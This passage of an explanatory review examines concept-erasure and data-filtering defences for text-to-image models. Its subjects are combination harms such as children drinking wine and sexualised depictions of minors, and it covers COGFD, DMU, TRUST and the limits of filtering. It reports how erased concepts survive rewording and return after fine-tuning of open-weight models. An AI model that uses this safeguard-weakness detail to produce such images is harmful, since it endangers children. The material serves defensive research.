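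| UCE | 38.60% | 10.76% | 65.67% | 89.06% | 93.07% | 70.17% |
| RECE | 32.36% | 6.92% | 71.53% | 80.58% | 86.48% | 66.97% |
| SPEED | 37.57% | 12.28% | 69.51% | 89.14% | 93.16% | 73.78% |
| Prompt Slider | 24.38% | 6.47% | 79.70% | 89.20% | 95.85% | 74.08% |
| KSCU | 44.62% | 13.13% | 61.00% | 88.24% | 91.32% | 71.41% |

KSCU had the highest defence rate, 44.62%, so more than half of its pictures still showed the harmful combination. ESD had the highest conditional defence rate, 14.89%, so with every method Zhang and colleagues used, at least 85% of the pictures that contained both parts were still harmful.

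Most of the improvement came from pictures with a part missing. Subtracting the share of such pictures from the defence rate leaves the share that show both parts harmlessly. That share is 4.0% for the unedited model, 5.6% for KSCU and 7.1% for SPEED, the best in the table. KSCU's defence rate rose by about 22 percentage points, and about 20 of those came from pictures that lacked the child, the wine or their equivalents in the other pairs. These edits did little to teach the model to draw the parts together safely. The automatic judge may be biased against any picture with both parts, but that would affect the unedited model too.

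RECE did the most damage. It lowered the rate at which the model drew single concepts from 95.93% to 86.48%, and the rate for harmless combinations by about nine points. KSCU lowered the single-concept rate by between four and five points. Most of the other methods barely affected harmless combinations, so at these settings the edits did not generally ruin the model's ability to compose a scene.

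The figures for unrelated concepts look worse, with losses of 10 to 22 points from a baseline of 88.52%, but that baseline is surprisingly high. Zhang and colleagues used prompts for other harmful pairs and counted how often the model drew both parts. Unedited SDXL did this for 81.28% of prompts across the ten pairs and 76.78% across all 51. If the right baseline is nearer 77%, no method lost much more than ten points.

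Zhang and colleagues caution that most of these methods were tuned for the older Stable Diffusion 1.4, which partly explains the weak results on SDXL. The modest losses on single concepts also suggest that many of the edits only weakened those concepts. A stronger edit could raise the defence rate. If UCE removed wine from SDXL as thoroughly as it removed French horns from the older model, pictures of children drinking wine would almost disappear, but so would all other pictures of wine. There would then be almost no pictures left for calculating the conditional defence rate.

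### Why erasure spreads to neighbouring concepts

Erasing wine can also unintentionally damage other concepts, such as beer or grape juice. Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026) argue in *You Can't Have It Both Ways* that some of this damage is unavoidable because related concepts share parts of the model's activation space.

They start by defining a region for each concept. Take every prompt that leads the model to draw a horse, and record the average cross-attention activation at one layer and one denoising step. These points, together with everything within a small distance ρ of them, form the horse region. The overlap coefficient κ is the share of this region that also belongs to other concepts:

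κ = volume(horse region ∩ all other regions) / volume(horse region).

It is 0 if horses have their region to themselves and 1 if they share all of it. The theorem then relates κ to two measures of an edit's success. The first, ε, is the highest probability that any prompt still produces a horse. The second, γ, is a limit on how far the edit moves the activations for prompts about other concepts, on average. Wang and colleagues prove that

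γ ≥ κ(1 − ε) / L,

where L is a constant that describes how sensitive the pictures are to changes in the activations. If κ is above zero, no edit can remove horses completely and leave all other activations where they were.

To prove the bound, suppose that a prompt used to produce a horse every time and now does so with probability at most ε. If that probability changes by at most L per unit the activation moves, the activation must have moved by at least (1 − ε)/L. A share κ of the horse region also belongs to donkeys, ponies and other concepts, so activations for those concepts move too. Averaging over them gives the bound.

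Wang and colleagues estimate L at about 0.174 for one layer of Stable Diffusion 1.4. For horses, κ is about 0.81, so reducing ε to 0.05 would move other concepts' activations by an average of at least 0.81 × 0.95 / 0.174, or about 4.4 units. For castles, where κ is 0.27, the minimum would be about 1.5 units.

The result depends on several assumptions:

- The probability of drawing a concept changes smoothly with the activation, at a rate of at most L. Wang and colleagues found no violation among several hundred pairs of prompts, though they ran this check on the unedited model only.
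- A successful edit moves every activation in the target's region by some minimum distance. They measured this for six methods that erased horses, and all six moved the activations noticeably.
- Prompts about other concepts land in the shared region with probability at least κ. This appears in the proof and is the hardest to accept. Taken literally, it would mean that at least 81% of prompts about everything else, including melons and police cars, land in territory shared with horses. It is more plausible if "other concepts" means only close neighbours.

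The bound also applies only to how far the activations move, not to how much the images degrade. A donkey's activation could move and still produce a good image of a donkey. The theorem gives a good reason to expect problems near the target, but only experiments can show how much they affect the images.

### Thirteen methods on horses, dogs and castles

Wang and colleagues ran thirteen erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with five targets: dog, bear, horse, cat and castle. They estimated κ for each target by collecting 50 activations per concept and counting how many of the target's activations were close to a neighbour's activations. Dogs had the highest value, 0.89, because puppies and labradors occupy much of the same space. Castles had the lowest, although they also have neighbours, such as fortresses and palaces.

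They then used a classifier to measure how often each edited model still drew the target, both when the prompt named it and when the prompt only gave context, such as a jockey at a racetrack. They also measured how often each edited model drew the neighbours correctly, as a percentage of the unedited model's rate.

STEREO, which trains against prompts designed to recover the erased concept, removed that concept from 99.8% of images whose prompts named it. Only 3.5% of indirect prompts still produced it, but the model kept 18.0% of its ability to draw neighbouring concepts. SEOT, which adjusts the text embedding during generation, kept 85.1% of that ability, but it removed the erased concept from 82.6% of images whose prompts named it, and 24.5% of indirect prompts still produced it.

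The damage from STEREO followed κ closely. After castles were erased, the model kept 32.0% of its ability to draw neighbouring buildings. After dogs were erased, it kept 1.8% of its ability to draw their neighbours. The other three targets fell between these two in the order κ predicted. These results agree with those of *Erasing More Than Intended?*.

The relationship is weaker elsewhere. Wang and colleagues added five targets with κ between 0.37 and 0.83 and tested four methods on them. The average preservation of neighbours fell steadily as κ rose, but only from 65.0% to 58.8%. STEREO also did poorly on castles, although that concept shares little of its space, so κ is much better for ranking the damage than for predicting its size. The value of κ also depends on the denoising step. Castles score 0.27 halfway through but 0.77 at an earlier step, although the ranking of concepts was more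 stable.

Evidence from newer models is limited. On SDXL, Wang and colleagues tested ESD on three targets, and preservation again fell as κ rose, from 90.9% for cats to 77.1% for dogs. On FLUX they could not measure κ reliably, but ESD caused the same kind of local damage, preserving 36% to 41% of neighbouring concepts and at least 95% of unrelated ones.

In these tests, Wang and colleagues targeted only types of object, not harmful content, artistic styles or combinations, so applying the theorem to children drinking wine is an inference. The theorem applies fairly directly if the target is wine. Erasing wine should also degrade concepts that share activation space with it. Erasing "child" would presumably do more damage, because that concept probably overlaps with babies, teenagers and people in general.

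If the target is the combination, its region lies entirely inside the region for "child", because every picture of a child drinking wine is also a picture of a child. κ is then 1, and the bound takes its highest value. But some of the movement counted as damage to "child" in the theorem is what the developer wants, a change to the pictures in which the child is drinking wine. A useful version for combinations would have to measure the overlap with harmless scenes only, such as a child drinking juice or a family dinner with wine on the table.

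### Methods built to spare the neighbours

Researchers who work on preservation could argue that crude methods cause much of this damage. Several newer methods explicitly try to protect other concepts. CPE adds small trainable gates to the model and a loss that anchors concepts other than the target. TRUST fine-tunes only the neurons most associated with the target, and SAFREE adjusts how strongly it filters the prompt to preserve the rest of its meaning. According to *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025), AdvUnlearn trains against adversarial prompts and also penalises changes to a list of concepts to retain.

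The experiments by Wang and colleagues provide good evidence for this reply. The table gives averages over the five targets, except for SAeUron, which they could test on only four.

| Method | Target removed when named | Neighbours preserved |
|---|---|---|
| UCE | 80.6% | 88.6% |
| SEOT | 82.6% | 85.1% |
| ESD | 80.7% | 80.6% |
| TRUST | 94.2% | 76.4% |
| EDiff | 79.4% | 73.4% |
| CPE | 99.6% | 71.9% |
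| AdvUnlearn | 98.5% | 71.5% |
| SAFREE | 91.4% | 64.7% |
| SAeUron | 78.4% | 59.0% |
| SLD | 99.6% | 58.8% |
| SalUn | 93.7% | 58.4% |
| RECE | 99.4% | 56.1% |
| STEREO | 99.8% | 18.0% |

CPE removed named targets almost as reliably as STEREO and preserved about four times as much of the neighbourhood. TRUST matched SalUn on removal and scored 18 points higher on preservation. The overlap between concepts can't explain differences this large between methods on the same targets. Most existing methods must therefore be well short of any limit the theorem imposes, and better engineering can still preserve much more.

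Wang and colleagues report that none of the thirteen methods both removed more than 90% of named targets and preserved more than 80% of the neighbours, though TRUST came closest. This is a fair description of current methods, but the thresholds are arbitrary and don't follow from the theorem.

SAeUron's position is unexpected because Wang and colleagues describe sparse methods as good at preserving neighbours. It averages 59.0%, but its results vary widely between targets, with a standard deviation of 37.8 points. Wang and colleagues suppressed only one feature per target, which may have been too few for concepts that the autoencoder had split across several features.

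Better preservation of neighbouring concepts solves only part of the problem for combination harms. Even if CPE left beer, grape juice and every other neighbour of wine intact, it would still remove wine from harmless pictures.

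## Edits aimed at the combination instead of its parts

A developer who wants to block pictures of children drinking wine but still allow pictures of restaurants and vineyards has to target the combination itself. Nie and colleagues call this task concept combination erasing, and their method for it is COGFD (Concept Graph-based high-level Feature Decoupling).

COGFD targets a theme d, which is a label for what a picture shows, such as underage drinking. The edited model should be much less likely to produce pictures of d and about as good as before at everything else. A theme covers many combinations of concepts, each written m = c₁ ∧ c₂ ∧ … ∧ cₖ, so COGFD first lists different versions of the theme and then fine-tunes the model against them.

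### A graph of one theme

The list starts from a single combination, such as "kids drink wine". The language model GPT-4 writes a small graph around it, using three relations:

- Conjunction splits the combination into its parts: kid, drink and wine.
- Equivalence connects wordings that mean the same thing, such as "children consume wine".
- Inclusion connects broader and narrower versions, such as "child consumes alcohol".

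A second GPT-4 agent reviews the graph and sends it back for correction until it finds no more errors. COGFD then picks one of the new combinations at random, builds another graph around it and merges the results.

The review matters because the image model will unlearn whatever combinations the graph contains. In one published example, the first agent listed "youth drinks beverage" as a version of underage drinking, and the reviewer had it changed to "youth drinks alcoholic beverages". Without the correction, COGFD could have trained the model not to draw teenagers drinking juice.

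### The loss

COGFD keeps a frozen copy of the original model and compares it with the copy in training. For a prompt p, let D(p) be the difference between the two copies' noise predictions, added up over the early denoising steps. For each combination m from the graph, with parts c₁ to cₖ, fine-tuning minimises

α · exp(−D(m)) + (1 − α) · exp(D(c₁) + … + D(cₖ)).

The first term shrinks as the predictions for "kids drink wine" move away from the original ones. The second grows if the predictions for "kid", "drink" or "wine" move too. Nie and colleagues set α to 0.1 and train only the cross-attention layers.

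With these numbers, the edit can move the parts only slightly, however far it moves the combination. Before training, every D is zero and the loss is exactly 1. Moving the combination can lower the loss by at most 0.1, so the loss stays below 1 only if the total D for the parts stays below ln(1/0.9), or about 0.105.

In the toy example, no linear edit applied to every input could remove a pair while leaving both parts intact. That limit doesn't apply to COGFD because the layers it trains are part of a nonlinear network, and because the input those layers receive for "wine" is already different when "child" is in the prompt.

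However, the loss doesn't specify what the model should draw instead. ESD trains the model to match a particular prediction, whereas COGFD only pushes it away from the old one, so the edited model could draw a child holding juice, a child alone or something unrecognisable. The loss also protects the parts only when they appear by themselves. It has no term for the harmless scenes closest to the target, such as a child drinking milk or a family dinner with wine on the table.

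### Why COGFD acts on the early steps

Stable Diffusion generates a picture by going from noise level 1,000 (pure noise) down to 0 (the finished picture). COGFD's loss covers only the early, noisy steps because that is when the model forms large structures.

Nie and colleagues tested this by restricting the loss to different ranges of noise levels in Stable Diffusion 1.5. They measured CLIP scores, which estimate how well an image matches a text. A good edit should lower the score for the combination without changing the scores for its parts.

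| Noise levels in the loss | Score for combinations | Score for parts |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 33.13 | 31.40 |
| 0–250 (end of denoising) | 30.97 | 30.24 |
| 250–500 | 31.05 | 30.09 |
| 500–750 | 29.57 | 29.90 |
| 750–1000 (start of denoising) | 22.38 | 29.75 |
| 990–1000 | 23.09 | 30.05 |

The parts dropped one to two points whichever range of noise levels the loss covered. The combinations dropped more than ten points, but only when that range included the start of denoising. In the last row, the loss covered only the first 1% of the noise levels and still had nearly the full effect.

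Dai, Zou and colleagues (2026) made the same design choice in *Compositional Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Hierarchically Grounded Semantic Surgery*. They remove one object from a prompt that mentions several by adjusting the prompt's embeddings during early denoising, while the model is still assigning attributes to objects. Otherwise, erasing the car from "a blue car next to a dog" can produce a blue dog.

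COGFD's headline result, a drop in CLIP score from 33.13 to 22.38, doesn't concern harmful scenes. Nie and colleagues took the targets for this experiment from UnlearnCanvas, where a combination is an object in a painting style, such as a cat in sketch style. CLIP scores also can't show why a picture stopped matching its prompt, because the score falls whether the model draws the cat in another style or draws no cat.

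Another set of ablations removed one relation at a time from the graph. Without conjunction, COGFD has no list of parts to protect, and the parts' score fell to 25.02. Without equivalence, it has fewer versions of the combination to train on, and the score for combinations fell only to 27.72. Removing inclusion had a smaller effect on combinations (24.61) and also lowered the parts' score by almost two points. So the graph helps both to erase combinations and to protect their parts.

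### One example against ninety-nine

To test coverage of a whole theme, Nie and colleagues built a dataset called HarmfulCmb. It has 100 combinations for each of ten themes, more than half of which concern minors. ChatGPT generated the combinations, and people kept those that led Stable Diffusion to produce pictures of the intended theme.

For each theme, the researchers gave every method one combination and tested it on the other 99, with five pictures for each. People checked whether each of the 495 pictures showed the theme. On all ten themes, COGFD produced fewer pictures showing the theme than ESD, UCE, SalUn and two other single-concept methods.

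This is good evidence that one example can be enough to protect against many versions of a theme. But COGFD expanded its one example into a graph before training, while the other methods had only the example. GPT-4 wrote the graphs and ChatGPT wrote the 99 test combinations, so the test combinations probably resemble what was in the graphs. A user's own wording might resemble it less.

The test also doesn't separate the effect of the graph from the effect of the loss. UCE accepts a list of concepts to edit, so the researchers could have given it the concepts from the same graph. That comparison would have shown whether COGFD's loss adds much once every method has a good list.

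### Do the parts survive?

Nie and colleagues also used UnlearnCanvas to measure collateral damage. They chose 100 combinations of ten objects and ten styles, and fine-tuned a separate model to remove each one until a classifier recognised neither the object nor the style in the model's pictures of the target. Then they prompted each model for the remaining combinations. If the target was a cat in sketch style, the important cases were cats in other styles and other objects in sketch style.

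| Method | Object recognised, same object in another style | Style recognised, same style with another object |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 98.8% | 98.8% |
| COGFD | 93.7% | 92.2% |
| SalUn | 91.6% | 42.8% |
| UCE | 87.3% | 73.1% |
| ESD | 47.5% | 41.1% |

ESD removed the sketched cat by damaging both cats and sketches, while SalUn mostly damaged the sketch style. COGFD preserved both cats and sketches, which matters most when the harm comes from a combination. It also did little damage elsewhere, as the average match between pictures and ordinary COCO captions fell from 30.90 to 30.74.

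The parts are not completely independent of the combination. The researchers saved several versions of each model during training and measured how closely the scores for the parts followed the score for the combination. Even COGFD, which had the lowest correlation, was at about 0.82. Correlation doesn't measure the size of a decline, and the parts declined only slightly under COGFD, but the result suggests that more training against the combination would continue to degrade them.

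Training continued until the classifier could find neither a cat nor a sketch in pictures of the target. If COGFD treated a child drinking wine in the same way, the picture would contain neither a recognisable child nor recognisable wine. Such an output would raise the defence rate, but it would not be a harmless picture of a child and wine.

### A weaker result on TwoHamsters

Zhang and colleagues tested COGFD and other erasure methods on SDXL. COGFD raised the defence rate from 22.75% to 37.57% and the conditional defence rate from 6.22% to 11.78%. ESD, which isn't designed specifically for combinations, did slightly better on both measures.

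COGFD was much better at avoiding damage. After the edit, the model still drew single concepts 95.44% of the time, down from 95.93%, and harmless combinations 89.62% of the time, down from 89.80%. The share of pictures that showed both parts harmlessly rose from 4.0% to 7.2%, the highest of any method tested, though barely ahead of SPEED. The remaining 11.6 points of the increase in the defence rate came from pictures with a part missing. More than 62% of COGFD's pictures still showed the harmful combination.

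Several differences between the two sets of experiments could explain the gap.

One difference between the studies is the base model and settings. Nie and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 1.5, while Zhang and colleagues used the larger SDXL with each method's default settings. The default amount of training may be too little for SDXL. Consistent with a weak edit, COGFD changed SDXL's output less than any other method did, as measured by FID, the distance between two sets of images. Stable Diffusion 1.5 also makes any edit look better on a plain defence rate, because it often fails to draw both parts of a combination even without an edit.

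The harms differ too. Most themes in HarmfulCmb involve a visible act with a common name, like underage drinking. Many pairs in TwoHamsters are harmful because of a social association that has no agreed name and may not involve any particular act. GPT-4 may be less able to list versions of such a harm, and those versions may share less of a pattern for the image model to unlearn. TwoHamsters prompts can also be long descriptions, while the published HarmfulCmb examples are short phrases.

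Another difference is that people judged the pictures for HarmfulCmb, while Zhang and colleagues used their automatic classifier. The classifier may be biased against pictures with both parts, which would put a method that tries to keep both parts and separate them at a particular disadvantage. But this bias can't be the whole explanation, because the classifier identifies individual concepts with more than 98% accuracy and found both parts in 69.64% of COGFD's pictures. The edit therefore left both parts in most pictures, whatever the right verdict on those pictures would be.

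Neither team's experiments can distinguish these explanations. Running COGFD's edited version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the TwoHamsters prompts and having people judge the images would at least isolate the effect of the prompts and the type of harm.

### Removing an object in some styles only

*Compositional Concepts Erasing* (Xiao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) introduced a newer method, Domain Manifold Unlearning (DMU), which removes an object in chosen styles but keeps that object in other styles and those styles for other objects. DMU uses labelled pictures of what to remove and what to keep, whereas COGFD needs only text. A platform might use DMU to stop a model from drawing a particular character in one studio's style.

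Suppose the developer wants to remove cats in Van Gogh's style. DMU sorts the training pictures into three sets:

- The positive set has cats in the styles to keep.
- The negative set has cats in Van Gogh's style.
- The anchor set has other objects in every style, including Van Gogh's.

For each picture x, DMU takes the activations at the narrowest point of the U-Net and averages them over all positions in the image, which gives a list of 1,280 numbers. A running average of these lists over the positive set serves as the direction for "cat". Let f(x) be the list for one picture and μ the running average, both scaled to length 1. The unlearning loss is

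−μ·f(x) if x is in the positive set, and
+μ·f(x) if x is in the negative set.

The product μ·f(x) is the cosine of the angle between the two. Minimising the loss keeps ordinary cats close to the cat direction and pushes Van Gogh cats away from it. The full training objective is

(ordinary denoising loss on the positive and anchor sets) + λ × (unlearning loss),

where λ was 0.15 in the main experiments. The denoising loss keeps the model able to draw everything that the developer wants to preserve.

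Xiao and colleagues also measured how tightly each set clustered around μ, using a concentration parameter κ that is 0 when there is no clustering. In one example, over 1,000 training steps, κ rose from 1,816 to 4,577 for the positive set and fell from 1,773 to 0 for the negative set, which means the model's activations no longer represented the unwanted pictures as pictures of the object.

The main experiments used UnlearnCanvas and Stable Diffusion 1.5. For each object, Xiao and colleagues removed six styles, all at once or one after another.

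| Method | Order of removal | Unwanted pairs removed | Same object recognised in other styles | Other objects recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | Together | 82.33% | 57.03% | 48.01% |
| DMU | Together | 87.07% | 89.36% | 85.63% |
| ESD | One after another | 100% | 11.91% | 23.97% |
| UCE | One after another | 100% | 21.77% | 19.46% |
| DMU | One after another | 91.13% | 84.24% | 82.52% |

ESD and UCE removed every unwanted pair when applied to the styles one after another, but they also destroyed most of the model's ability to draw anything else. DMU left some unwanted pairs in place but kept more than 80% of both kinds of harmless picture.

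The comparison favours DMU because DMU trains on pictures of what to keep, whereas ESD needs only the name of its target. In an ablation, Xiao and colleagues stopped pulling those pictures (the positive set) towards μ, and recognition of the object in other styles fell from 89.36% to 38.15%.

DMU also worked on SDXL. It removed all of the unwanted pairs, and a classifier still recognised the object in other styles 98.10% of the time. Combination edits can therefore work on SDXL, which makes it less likely that the base model alone explains COGFD's weak result on TwoHamsters. However, DMU uses far more guidance, and its targets are much simpler.

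### Why a painted cat is an easier target

UnlearnCanvas has only about 1,000 possible pairs of object and style, each with its own sample pictures, so a developer can show the model examples of everything to remove and everything to keep. But nobody has a complete set of harmless scenes with children and drinks. For an edit against underage drinking, the examples to keep would need to include milk, juice, family dinners, parents with a glass of wine and much more.

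A style also combines with every object in roughly the same way, by changing the look of the whole picture. DMU relies on this when it averages activations over all positions, which Xiao and colleagues justify by noting that style is generally independent of layout. This averaging would discard much of the information that distinguishes a child drinking wine from a parent drinking wine beside a child.

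The labels are also clearer. A classifier can decide whether a picture shows a cat in Van Gogh's style, and the answer doesn't depend on the time or place. Whether a picture of a child at a table with a bottle is harmful can depend on both, so DMU would need a person or a reliable judge to sort such pictures into positive and negative sets before training.

Xiao and colleagues tested DMU on the same closed list of object-style pairs they trained it to remove, so the results don't show whether the edit extends to unseen combinations. Each experiment also covered only one object. With 25 or 30 styles to remove, DMU needed 2,000 training steps instead of 1,000 to get back to about 85% removal.

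### Editing the relation between two objects

Few other methods target combinations. *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation* (2026), for example, leaves compositional erasure to future work.

The main exception is TRUST, which did well on single concepts in the thirteen-method comparison. Mansi, Kori and colleagues designed it to handle combinations as well (*Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning*, 2026). At every training step, TRUST generates a picture of the target with the model, calculates which cross-attention weights most affect the picture's CLIP score, and trains only those weights. It repeats the calculation each time because the important weights change as the model changes.

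For combinations, Mansi and colleagues recommend a loss that makes the model's noise prediction less sensitive to the selected weights. A second term preserves the model's predictions on ordinary photographs. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, erasing one combination lowered its CLIP score from 31.32 to 19.34, while the average for other prompts fell to 30.43. Erasing four combinations, including children drinking alcohol, gave scores of 21.09 for the erased combinations and 30.72 for other prompts. They also report that their method, TRUST, preserved the individual concepts better than COGFD and needed 60 training steps instead of 150.

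In a set of sample pictures, TRUST stopped the model from drawing a cat on a table but left it able to draw a cat under a table. Both scenes have the same objects, so removing either object would not produce this result. An edit against underage drinking would have to make a similar distinction at a family dinner, where children and alcohol can both be present without harm. However, with the loss that Mansi and colleagues recommend for combinations, the model sometimes left out one of the objects instead. An alternative loss, which penalises the number of important weights, separated the two scenes more cleanly.

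CLIP is a weak point in this evidence because TRUST uses CLIP scores to choose which weights to train, and Mansi and colleagues also use them to measure much of its success. CLIP often confuses arrangements, as in the experiments with coloured shapes, so its scores could lead TRUST to the weights for "cat" and "table" without finding anything specific to "on". A test with human judges and many different relations would be more convincing. The team's tests against adversarial prompts cover nudity but not combinations, so they don't show whether a reworded request would bring an erased combination back.

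### Listing every way to express a theme

COGFD, DMU and TRUST all need a developer to specify what to remove. COGFD automates the most of this work, but Mansi and colleagues object that it protects only against the scenarios in its graph. The ten-theme test suggests that they overstate the problem, since training on the graph helped with many combinations that the developer had not supplied. Their objection still matters, because even a simple theme has a great many versions.

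The published graph for "kids drink wine" has seven terms for the child, six for drinking and seven for the drink, counting the original words. These terms can form 7 × 6 × 7 = 294 combinations, but the graph lists only six of these or similar phrases as whole combinations. For the rest, COGFD depends on the edit spreading from the listed phrases to similar ones. A developer could run more rounds, but each would add training time and more chances for an error like "youth drinks beverage".

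A dictionary can do some of this more reliably. Dai and colleagues use WordNet, a database that records which things are kinds of other things, to recognise that a request for a poodle is a request for a mammal. Their system also checks compound nouns, so that erasing mammals doesn't affect a baseball bat. The same lookup could establish that a toddler is a child and that rosé is a wine, but not that a toast at a teenager's birthday party might be underage drinking, because that depends on what is in the glasses and how old the guests are.

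Someone also has to recognise underage drinking as a problem and enter an example before GPT-4 can expand it into a graph. For a harm that depends on a new meme or a local association, there may be no example until people have started making the pictures. The developer would then have to build another graph, fine-tune the model again and check that the new edit had not damaged the individual concepts or undone the earlier edits.

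## Sexualised depictions of minors and the choice of which part to remove

Sexualised depictions of minors are easier to specify than underage drinking, which has too many versions to list in advance. The law defines the harm, and the definition has two parts. In the United States, child sexual abuse material is any visual depiction of "sexually explicit conduct" that involves a person under 18. Most image generators need to be able to draw children, and some developers allow sexual images of adults, but no developer can allow sexual images of children.

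Developers should remove known abuse images from training data, which they can find by matching digital fingerprints, but this doesn't stop a model from producing new ones. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* that a model trained on pictures of children and on adult sexual content may combine the two without ever having seen an abuse image.

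The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material online and works to get it taken down, identified 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos of such abuse in 2025, up 14% on the previous year (*‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high*, IWF, 2026). In October 2026 the IWF (2026) reported that it had found more AI-generated images in the first half of the year than in all of 2025. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) gives the counts as 6,310 for the first half of 2026 and 4,512 for all of 2025.

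Children are also reporting more sexual images of themselves that they believe are fake. The CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026) counts 420 such reports in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025, though some of these images may have been made with ordinary editing software. All of these figures depend partly on how hard people look for such images and how willing children are to report them. They also don't show how many of the images came from models with any safeguard.

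### Keeping one of the two parts out

If a model can combine two concepts it learned separately, the obvious defence is to keep it from learning one of them. Creţu and colleagues call this concept filtering. The developer chooses a set of concepts, removes every training picture that shows any of them, and trains the model from scratch on the rest. To prevent abuse material, the set has to include children, sexually explicit conduct or both. Removing either one also removes the abuse images, since each contains both.

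A more drastic option is to remove people altogether. Creţu and colleagues describe an earlier model that Nichol and colleagues trained this way, and its developers could not get it to draw a person. That seems to be enough to prevent direct misuse, but few customers would want a general image generator that can't draw people.

The narrower version has become a policy recommendation. Thorn (2024), a nonprofit that builds technology to protect children from sexual abuse, and All Tech Is Human, which works on responsible technology, recommend, among other measures, keeping pictures of children out of training sets that include adult sexual content. In April 2024 they announced that nine companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, had committed to a set of child-safety principles for generative AI, and Thorn's page now lists eleven.

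The pledges leave companies some discretion. Meta (2024), for example, committed to the principles "to be applied as appropriate". Thorn published a first annual update on the companies' progress, *Safety by Design* (2025), in October 2025. But a company can follow a recommendation faithfully and still get little protection from it. Creţu and colleagues found that nobody had tested whether filtering out children achieves its purpose.

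### Finding the children in a training set

Training sets for image generators can contain billions of pictures, too many for people to check, so a developer needs an automatic detector. Creţu and colleagues tested more than 20. Some estimated ages from faces or bodies, some answered questions about the picture, and others searched captions for keywords or passed them to a language model.

They ran the detectors on hand-labelled samples of about 10,000 pictures of people from CC3M and about 2,000 pictures from LAION-Face, both public datasets. For each type of information, the table shows the detector that found the most children.

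| Information used | CC3M: children found | CC3M: other pictures wrongly flagged | LAION-Face: children found | LAION-Face: other pictures wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caption only | 58.8% | 5.9% | 67.5% | 7.0% |
| Picture only | 87.9% | 10.9% | 86.1% | 7.1% |
| Both | 93.9% | 35.0% | 92.4% | 13.3% |

Even the best detector missed 6% of the pictures with children. In a set of two billion pictures, that would leave millions undetected. Using captions as well as pictures helped, but on CC3M it also tripled the rate of false alarms.

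Cost is another obstacle. Checking two billion pictures one at a time would take between 10 and 476 years, depending on the detector. A company can spread the work over many machines, but it has to pay for them. For LAION-Face, Creţu and colleagues used a cheaper detector that found 87.3% of the children, because the best one would have been too slow and expensive.

Filtering removed about 27% of each dataset. The team estimates that roughly 9,800 pictures of children remained in CC3M (about 0.6% of the remaining pictures) and 519,000 in LAION-Face (about 2%). Their figures imply that about three-quarters of the pictures removed from CC3M didn't show a child.

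### A child wearing glasses

Creţu and colleagues then trained image generators from scratch on the original and the filtered datasets. They could not lawfully or ethically test for abuse material, so they replaced "sexually explicit conduct" with "wearing glasses" and measured how hard it was to generate images of a child wearing glasses.

They describe misuse as a game. The player may first alter the model, then enters a prompt, and wins if the picture shows the forbidden combination. If each attempt succeeds with probability r, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

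1 − (1 − r)ⁿ.

Their measure of difficulty, Q, is the smallest number of attempts that gives at least a 95% chance of one or more successes. It is a much harsher test than a defence rate. The best erasure method on TwoHamsters had a defence rate of 44.62%, which gives a Q of only 4. A defence rate of 95% would give a Q of 59, and even 99% would give only 299. Someone determined to produce illegal images may well try 299 times. A company that runs a closed service could notice the attempts and suspend the account, but nobody can do that for a model running on a private computer.

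Filtering made the proxy harder to produce. Raters were about two points less confident, on a seven-point scale, that the filtered models' pictures showed a child wearing glasses. The children they did see looked seven to eight years older, on average, than those from the unfiltered models.

The difficulty was still low, with Q at most 12 for the filtered CC3M model and at most 9 for the filtered LAION-Face model. A Q of 12 means that roughly one attempt in five succeeded. These values may understate the benefit of filtering, because a picture counted as a success if a rater was even slightly confident about it. Still, Q would be reassuring only if a stricter threshold changed the results enormously.

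Creţu and colleagues expect filtering to be even less effective for large commercial models, because more pictures of children would remain in a larger dataset and the models would generalise better. The lower Q on LAION-Face fits this prediction but is weak evidence for it, because the two datasets differ in more than size. LAION-Face consists of pictures with faces, and the detector missed a larger share of the children in it.

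The results were worse for open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. After the team trained the filtered models further on the missing concept, the LAION-Face model took no more attempts than the unfiltered one, and the CC3M model took only one more.

A better detector wouldn't fix this. Creţu and colleagues simulated perfect filtering by testing an image generator on a cartoon character that first appeared after the model was trained. No prompt they tried produced the character, but after further training, the model drew it wearing glasses in at least 85 of 100 pictures. They conclude that filtering offers limited protection for closed models and none for open-weight ones.

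### Playgrounds and mothers

Filtering out children also removes things that often appear with them. Creţu and colleagues prompted each model 50 times for three related concepts, "playground", "mother" and "woman", and had people rate the results.

The model trained on filtered LAION-Face was worse at drawing playgrounds, but the one trained on filtered CC3M wasn't, probably because more than half of CC3M's pictures contain no people, so plenty of empty playgrounds remained. Filtering didn't change how often the models drew a woman when asked for one, and it sometimes made mothers easier to draw, perhaps because the remaining pictures of mothers were simpler. But the mothers looked older, and on LAION-Face both mothers and women looked more like paintings than photographs.

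The team tried again with detectors that raised fewer false alarms. On LAION-Face, mothers no longer looked significantly older and women no longer looked more like paintings. On CC3M, the new filter made playgrounds harder to draw and mothers more stylised, which the first filter hadn't done. So false alarms explain some of the damage, but a more precise detector doesn't reliably prevent it.

A standard measure of image quality showed no significant change in most comparisons, so a developer who relied on it could miss the loss of playgrounds. Larger datasets should make the related concepts easier to draw, since more examples would remain after filtering. They wouldn't necessarily correct the shift in how mothers look, because the filter would still remove images of some kinds of mothers more often than others.

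### Removing sexual content instead

The other option is to keep the concept of children and remove sexual content. Data filtering has worked poorly for this too. The developers of one family of open image models trained it without pictures that a classifier scored as likely to be sexual, but according to Creţu and colleagues, later studies showed the models could still generate sexually explicit images.

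Part of the difficulty is deciding what to filter. "Under 18" is a fairly clear line, even if age is hard to judge from a picture. "Sexually explicit conduct" is much vaguer, which is one reason Creţu and colleagues chose to filter images of children. A broad filter for sexual content would remove classical nudes, medical illustrations and beach photographs, while a narrow one would leave material the model could still learn from.

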